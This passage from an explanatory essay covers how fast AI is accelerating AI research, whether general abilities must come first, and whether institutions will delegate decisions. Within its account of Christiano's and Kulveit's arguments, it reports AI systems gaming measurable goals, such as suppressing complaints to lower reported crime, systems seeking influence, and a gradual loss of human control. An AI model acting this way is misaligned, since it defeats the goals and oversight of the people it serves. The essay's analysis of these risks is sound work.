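| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The 1.4 figure doesn't fit well with the main conclusion. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

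The shape of the rise is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, finds that the data also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the previous rate, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

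METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. In an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

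Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions matter a great deal for the dispute over weak links. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check the evidence for that finding.

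METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free model access for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements suggests that the access was worth having. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, as Brinsa recounts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models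 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). They and other forecasters moved their dates earlier as a result.

The effect on researchers must be larger than the effect on progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on the assessment, reasons as follows:

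1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. For instance, if each had contributed half, the algorithms would need to go three times as fast, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
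3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is an uplift of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But METR discounted this sort of evidence in May. The bottleneck formula also gives reason for doubt, because a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless AI accelerates at least 90% of a researcher's work. That is a lot for AI that still can't contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training. Both could be true if people direct and AI does nearly everything else, but then people must spend very little time directing.

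The second step is also the most open to objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the computing power for training models, where METR ruled out faster growth. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if Anthropic increased research computing in proportion to AI uplift. Under Greenblatt's exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the gain when labour and research computing grow by the same factor, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

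Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, since the company has not published the figures. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made more experiments worth running, AI is still an indirect cause. The distinction between AI labour and computing matters most for forecasts, because AI labour can grow as fast as the models improve, but more computing requires chips that manufacturers have to make and companies have to buy.

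These estimates all concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to "messy" work. If it doesn't extend far, compounding could produce systems that are extraordinary at programming and mathematics but little better at guiding a business through a year of financial trouble. However, AI research also involves messy work, such as judging which idea is worth a month of computing time. As AI takes over the programming, that judgement will limit the pace of research, so the gains can't compound very far unless the models improve at it too.

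## Whether general abilities must come first

People at AI companies still make the open-ended decision of which research idea deserves a month of computing time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

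This arrangement could simply be caution. People who favour the general-intelligence route think it reflects something the models lack, and their argument has three premises:

1. Open-ended decisions require certain general abilities, such as learning from experience on the job.
2. Present methods of building AI do not supply those abilities.
3. Tools, stored notes and extra checking cannot stand in for them.

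If all three premises are true, improving and combining today's abilities won't be enough, and machines won't make decisions of this kind competently until someone works out how to build the missing abilities. The argument doesn't imply a date, because premise 2 is about present methods and could be true now but false in two years.

### Which abilities are supposed to be missing

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, complained in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that models do not get better at a job by doing it. A new employee may be worse than the model on the first day, but after six months knows what the employer likes and has learned from dozens of small failures. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. The notes would never be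 good enough to teach someone to play. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, stresses the ability to adapt to new situations. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. On this definition, a program that has played millions of chess games has shown skill but not much intelligence. The worry for AI that makes decisions is that the most important case may be unlike anything in its training data. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI.

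Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, stresses models of the physical world, which let a person foresee what an action will do before taking it. LeCun doubts that a system can learn such models from text. Gary Marcus stresses reliable reasoning, and has long argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on problems unlike those they trained on. Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules.

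These are four separate claims, and few decisions require all four abilities. Renegotiating a loan over a year requires learning along the way, but hardly requires predicting what happens to a cup when someone pushes the table. Even if the premises hold for one ability, it follows only that this ability must come first. To conclude that general intelligence must come first, a defender must add that any system with the missing ability would also have nearly all the others. That is more plausible than it was in 2019, because the leading models can already do so many kinds of tasks.

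### Whether difficult work needs them

The Remote Labor Index is the best test so far of how much professional work models can do without these abilities. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human graders compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

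In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* reports that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects in April 2026. In November, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% (about 99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Each project starts afresh, so the agents did all this without learning from earlier ones. The failures in 2025 were also more mundane than one would expect from the critics' list. In 46% of the failed projects the work was of poor quality, in 36% it was incomplete, and in 18% the files were empty, corrupt or otherwise unusable (some had more than one problem). When an agent delivers eight seconds of an eight-minute video, the lack of a theory of the physical world is probably not the main reason.

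This is good evidence that a lot of skilled work does not require on-the-job learning. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended decisions, because the client has already defined the project. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to the client or waiting a long time to see whether it succeeded, which is where Patel would expect experience to matter most. Even the best model's work was unacceptable on almost six in ten projects.

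### Whether present methods can supply judgement

Premise 2 had wide support among researchers at the start of 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

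The answers reflect opinion at that date, and the question was ambiguous. "Current approaches" might have meant only bigger pre-training runs, or also the reinforcement learning that companies had just begun to scale up. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), describes how reinforcement learning grew from a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 to the majority. A respondent who doubted that pre-training alone would be enough could have been right and still have been surprised by what followed.

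Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR's latest tests also measure judgement directly, using tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

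Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR graded the designs of a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that none was good enough for METR to use. These statements are consistent if the bar is lower than the standard METR needs for its own research. The models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. There were only a few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

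*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of the same kind of judgement. It uses 560 short texts that each take a position in philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument against a detailed rubric, covering points such as whether the argument is correct and how central it is to the position. Models rate the same arguments. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, so 0 means no correlation and 100 means a perfect one. The realistic maximum is about 85 because experts disagree with each other.

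This test makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from questions about decision theory, which the best models have nearly mastered, and the last 20% from consistency checks. For instance, a model's forecasts are inconsistent if it gives a firm a 10% chance of defaulting but a 15% chance of defaulting *and* losing its largest customer. Since perfect scores are possible on the last two parts, the realistic maximum for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

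One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the test's arguments, so a high score largely means that the model agrees with Cooper and a few colleagues. They checked their ratings against each other, and for about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. The experts agreed with each other more than with the models. Little more can be done to check ratings without an answer key, but the agreement doesn't show that a model with the right ratings could come up with a good argument by itself.

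Developers may be able to train this kind of judgement directly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning, and proposes using the method to build reward models, which score another model's answers during training. If that works, developers will be able to train at least part of what people mean by judgement without a new paradigm, and premise 2 will be false for that part.

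### Barriers that fell

Supporters of the accumulation route point out that critics have often said AI could not do something shortly before it did. In 2022 LeCun predicted that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer this question somewhat consistently within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of science questions written for people with doctorates, but in October 2024 OpenAI's o1 got 70% of them right, about as many as the specialists. LeCun now expects AGI within "several years", according to 80,000 Hours.

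The failure of LeCun's example does not refute his broader claim, because answering a question about a table in words is different from predicting what will happen in a scene. Khoja and Hiscott describe IntPhys 2, a test in which a model watches a video and must judge whether the events are physically possible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. On a test of spatial reasoning, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, compared with a human average of 88.9%.

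The main counter-reply is that barriers have fallen mostly where someone can check the answer. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, raised this about METR's first results, arguing that progress on software, where verified training material is plentiful, need not carry over to other fields. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this some support. It calls METR's earlier tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

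Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, answers that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd's examples come from work without simple answers:

- On a test of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.
- On a test of research taste, models design experiments to improve an AI system, and better designs reach the same result with less computing power. Progress sped up around the start of 2026.
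- Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later Griffin said that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months.

Todd also cites the growing sales of partly AI-written books, but these are evidence of demand more than of judgement. The legal result is better evidence, though 16% is far from competence. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

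The lag depends on that pace. If models can do checkable tasks that take a person 32 hours, but judgement tasks of only one hour, the gap is five doublings. They would reach 32 hours on judgement tasks in 20 months if the length they can handle doubles every four months, or in five years if it doubles every year. Todd thinks harder-to-check work is a couple of years behind, which assumes something close to the faster pace. By Todd's extrapolation, models will match experts at judging arguments in the first half of 2028, while Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores to start levelling off near the maximum around August 2027.

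"Checkable" is also a matter of degree, and the evidence gets thinner as checking gets slower.

| How people find out whether the work is good | Example | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| A program tests it in seconds | ARC-AGI-3 games | Under 8% to at least 62.7% in two months |
| A person compares it with a professional's work | Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
| Experts assess it and may disagree | Designing evaluations for METR | "Clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year |
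| Events years later | Rescuing a struggling borrower | No comparable test |

The second row is a problem for the strict version of the counter-reply, because no program can certify that a client would accept an animation. But a person can watch the animation in a few minutes, and a developer can pay people to do this thousands of times. The real dispute is about the last row. A benchmark needs a way to score answers, so the work that is hardest to check hardly appears in benchmark results, whether or not models are good at it.

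Checkability doesn't explain everything, either. In November, OpenAI reported how its agents perform on tasks from its own researchers. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs a trained model), even though code is the standard example of work that a program can test. The inference tasks probably depended on knowing a large, unfamiliar system, which is closer to Patel's complaint than to Marcus's.

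If the lack of a general ability blocked progress, scores on the tasks that need that ability should stay flat while others rise. MIT FutureTech examined whether AI suddenly becomes good at a set of tasks ("crashing waves") or improves gradually across many (a "rising tide"). It found a rising tide across thousands of real-world tasks. This counts slightly against premise 2, although the tasks were ones that a model can do in text.

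### Whether notes, tools and checks can fill the gaps

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of software substituting for an ability, because OpenAI's own software raised the same GPT-6 Astra model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. In these games, the right software made up for almost all of what had looked like a failure to adapt.

A job lasts much longer than a game, and Khoja and Hiscott think that lasting memory may require updating the model's weights as it learns. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggesting that developers might do this while the model works. If developers succeed, the dispute over whether notes can replace memory will matter much less, because the model will have actual memory. Until then, the fair test of Patel's saxophone argument would be to give a model and a new employee the same job for six months and then compare them, since tests that last hours or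 days can't settle it.

Extra checking is the other proposed substitute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, helps in judging it. The researchers built the exam's 544 questions, which people find easy, from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

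Marcus could fairly cite this as evidence of unreliability, but it also shows that the errors are scattered. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, it would answer 97% correctly on all five tries. If it had an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each try, that share would be 86% (0.97^5). Majority voting can correct scattered errors. With a 97% chance of being right on each try, the majority of three independent tries is right 99.7% of the time. Voting helps less if a model reliably fails one wording of a question and passes another, and the 86% figure includes both random and wording-dependent failures.

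Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning improved those answers far less than it improved answers about text. A system that has misread an image may reason carefully from the wrong facts. This might be tolerable for a business loan, where most of the evidence is text and numbers, but surgery and driving depend on seeing correctly.

Weak judgement is the hardest flaw to correct with a checker, because the checker needs judgement too. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could grade AI even in business strategy, because it is easier to tell whether a strategy is good than to invent one. People often do find judging easier than inventing. But the models METR tested did worse than people at both rating philosophical arguments and designing evaluations, so for now a model that checks another model's judgement may approve the same bad ideas.

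### How each result bears on the premises

| Result | Premise 1: general abilities are necessary | Premise 2: present methods don't supply them | Premise 3: nothing can stand in for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Weakens it for well-briefed projects | Weakens it | No bearing |
| METR's evaluation designs | No bearing | Strengthens it for 2026, but the trend weakens it | No bearing |
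| Rating philosophical arguments | No bearing | The same | Strengthens it, since checkers share the weakness |
| IntPhys 2 | No bearing | Strengthened it in 2025 | No bearing |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | No bearing | Strengthens it slightly | No bearing |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No bearing | Weakens it for novelty in closed games | Weakens it over short periods |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | No bearing | Strengthens it slightly, for reliability and vision | Weakens it for scattered errors, strengthens it for vision |

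Premise 2 is weakening fastest, and whether premise 3 holds depends on the ability and on how long the job lasts. The first column is nearly empty because researchers mostly measure whether models have an ability, and seldom whether a decision needs it. To test that, a bank, for example, would have to risk its own money by giving real, open-ended decisions to a system that lacks an ability such as on-the-job learning, then follow the results for long enough to compare them with those of experienced people.

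## Whether institutions will hand over decisions

However capable a machine becomes, a bank does not have to give it authority over open-ended lending decisions. Some researchers expect competition to push institutions into delegating such decisions anyway. Others expect institutions to delegate slowly and to keep control of whatever they delegate.

### The pressure to delegate

The simplest reason to delegate is cost. Suppose a loan officer's review of a $7,000 application costs $50. If the lender loses 60% of the loan in a default, each default costs $4,200, so the reviews pay for themselves only if they prevent at least one default in every 84 applications (4,200 ÷ 50). As the lender's model improves, fewer bad loans reach the officer, and eventually the reviews cost more than they save. On a $2 million business loan, a default costs $1.2 million, so a $5,000 review pays for itself if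 it prevents one default in every 240 applications. If cost were the only consideration, institutions would therefore delegate small, frequent decisions first, as lenders have done.

Competition adds to this pressure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies with strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than rivals without it, and may eventually lose their markets. They expect the process to reinforce itself:

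1. Companies that expect AI to take over a task stop training people for it, so the human alternative gets worse.
2. As AI does more of the work, less income goes to workers, who now receive about 60% of American output as pay. They then have less influence as consumers.
3. Governments that tax AI profits instead of wages depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them, as already happens in some states that live on oil.
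4. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would slow its adoption.

People could lose most of their influence over the economy and the state in this way, even if nobody planned it and no AI system sought power.

Christiano (2019) gives a related account, centred on goals, in *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. A police force that uses it to reduce *reported* crime may end up with a system that suppresses complaints. For a while people notice such problems and correct the measure, but eventually the corrections become too complex for human reasoning, so people have to automate them too. Christiano thinks some states may try to slow this process but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

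In both arguments, the loss of human influence could begin without a generally intelligent system. Kulveit and colleagues say many small shifts could add up to such a loss without any single transformative advance. Christiano also worries about systems that learn to seek influence for themselves, and thinks this danger is the same whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents.

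The later stages assume much more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that outcompetes people in almost all of their roles in society. According to a LessWrong note accompanying a summary of the debate about Christiano's essay, narrow, passive tools would not be enough. No single system has to match people at everything, but by the end the systems together nearly would. In replies to readers, Christiano added that dangerous AI would probably arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, so people might have little time between losing control and the start of that period. His account is therefore a weak reason to expect machines to run society long before AGI, although they could take over particular decisions much earlier.

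Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow them down. People organise against changes they dislike, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause a political conflict before the AI exists. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly these scenarios unfold, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions but expect it to be a stopgap, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

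### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and reorganising institutions around them.

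Their evidence includes a list of about 50 ways in which institutions use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most of these programs use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason institutions still use them, because complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. For example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

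This is good evidence that modern AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work, but not that institutions are slow to delegate. The same list shows that they have widely adopted simple formulas (Robodebt's used nothing more advanced than division) for decisions that matter a great deal to people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition favours the reckless. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies stop racing to cut corners when regulation makes them pay for the harm they cause. Cars suit this argument because crashes are visible and regulators can trace them to a company, whereas a lender's unfair refusals are much harder to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military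 AI out of their analysis, although Kulveit and colleagues consider it one of the areas with the strongest incentives to adopt AI early.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every AI decision will usually fail, because the person will approve decisions without checking them or a less safe competitor will win. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. But an audited system that acts without approval is still an autonomous decision-maker under the three conditions used here. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether machines will make individual decisions than about whether people will keep the power to change or remove the machines.

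*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that their thesis does not depend on the latest model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they discouraged readers from adopting their view on the grounds that GPT-5 was disappointing. This protects the thesis from overreactions to any one release, good or bad, but it also makes it hard to say what would refute the thesis within a few years.

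Their work in 2026 keeps this position and refines it. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. If they are right, an institution that delegates decisions based on average scores will do so too early.

### How many businesses use AI, and for how much

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Kulveit and colleagues could cite the higher figure as evidence that institutions will hand over decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the overall figure as evidence that adoption is slow.

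Like ChatGPT's user numbers, these figures measure use, not delegation. Narayanan and Kapoor show how misleading such counts can be with an estimate from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but their use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimate is more than two years old and the share of hours must be higher now, but the distinction between use and delegation still matters.

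### Human review in software companies

Software development best shows what happens to human review when AI speeds up the work before it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of them did not increase.

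Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who review code and launch products. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At 0 the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that more of one can better make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

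(½ · *A*^(−3) + ½ · *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code, *H* is human work on reviewing and launching it, and both start at 1. (The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25.)

| Code (*A*) | Human work (*H*) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Once developers produce 2.8 times as much code, even unlimited additional code would add almost nothing to output, but doubling the capacity for review and launch would nearly double it. A company can get that capacity by hiring people or by letting AI do the reviewing. Review is a safeguard, but the better AI gets at the work that comes before it, the more the company gains by delegating the review to AI as well.

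He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a company that did this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). They did so in ten months. The total number of proposed changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

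Because the total grew so much, the shares understate the shift. The table converts them into approximate numbers of changes.

| Human review | Out of 100 changes before | Out of the 310 changes later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

The number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold, even though people wrote more review comments in total than before.

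The company may have been right to do this. Developers later had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though their measures could miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's own target could not reveal such problems either, because it counted merged changes regardless of who had checked them. That target is a small example of the measurable goals that worry Christiano.

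Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 71% said they now spend more of their reviews on high-level matters such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. This division of labour makes sense if AI catches the small errors. However, developers who used AI for reviewing did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume. Developers rated other remedies more helpful, such as making authors check their own changes before submitting them.

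Organisations have responded to the same pressure in opposite ways. Newman and colleagues note that StrongDM, a software company, forbids human review of the code its agents write, while the Debian project's guidelines require it for every change. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people still have a choice, but doesn't show whether both policies can survive competition.

### The hurricane forecast

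The US National Hurricane Center uses a very capable AI model but has not handed its forecasting decisions over to it. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the Center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models beat the Center's official forecasts of storms' paths over nearly every forecast period in 2025. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that DeepMind's model was still ahead in the 2026 season through September 6, by up to 30% at five days.

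Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still write the official forecast. The National Weather Service says they first tested the AI models with partners, then began using them as guidance alongside their other tools. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that the model improved the prediction for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, while the Center issued the warnings.

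Forecasters have reasons to edit the output of a model that beats them. They don't know in advance which model will do best in a given storm, and a storm's path is only part of the forecast. The Cayman Compass reports that in a Rice University study some AI-generated storms looked realistic but broke the physical rules that govern real storms, and that the models tended to make the storms' inner cores too large. Errors like these affect predictions of wind damage, rain and flooding. According to the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026), most of the models also start from the same European estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, so a mistake there could cause errors in all of them at once.

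Several things would have to change for the model to become the decision-maker:

- The Center would have to publish the model's forecasts without a forecaster's approval. This is technically easy.
- Someone would have to write a rule that turns a forecast into a warning. Suppose that preparing a stretch of coast costs $30 million and prevents $300 million of harm if the hurricane arrives. A warning then pays on average when the chance of arrival is above 10%. The model can estimate the chance, but people would have to decide beforehand what a life is worth and how many false alarms the public will tolerate.
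- The model would need a good record in unusual storms. This will take years, because an average Atlantic season has only about 14 named storms.
- The Center would need a reason to remove the forecaster, and at present it has hardly any. No rival issues official American hurricane warnings, and full forecasts normally come out every six hours, which leaves time for a person to check them, unlike the orders from Knight Capital's program.

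Even then, the model would not decide who has to leave home, because state and local officials order evacuations.

The case shows that an institution can keep making a decision itself after a machine becomes better at an important part of it. It is weak evidence about banks or software companies, because the Center has no competitors or heavy caseload pushing it to delegate. A severe shortage of forecasters could create similar pressure.

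### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the delegation of decisions to automated systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

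The rule has exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, and can contest the decision. A European lender might therefore be able to automate the decision on the $7,000 loan as long as an employee will reconsider a refusal on request. The program would still decide autonomously, since the employee gets involved only afterwards.

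The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by adding a person who clicks "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. Formal approval by the lender's staff is therefore not necessarily enough.

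The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of uses it classes as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and determining who gets public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act also warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. With a few exceptions, such as some uses of biometric identification, it does not require a person to approve each decision, so it allows a good deal of autonomous decision-making. This approach is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

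The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that AI would advance faster than regulators could adapt, but it also happened partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

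The GDPR and the AI Act mainly protect individuals. A $2 million loan to a company falls largely outside them, although banking supervisors have their own rules about how banks manage credit risk. The two laws therefore restrict automating the simple $7,000 loan more than the business loan, which requires much more judgement.

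## Forecasting from measured task performance

A bank that is free to automate its business lending still needs a system that can do the work. One way to forecast when such a system will exist is to measure what AI can do now and how fast it has been improving, then extrapolate the trend. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

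### How METR measures a time horizon

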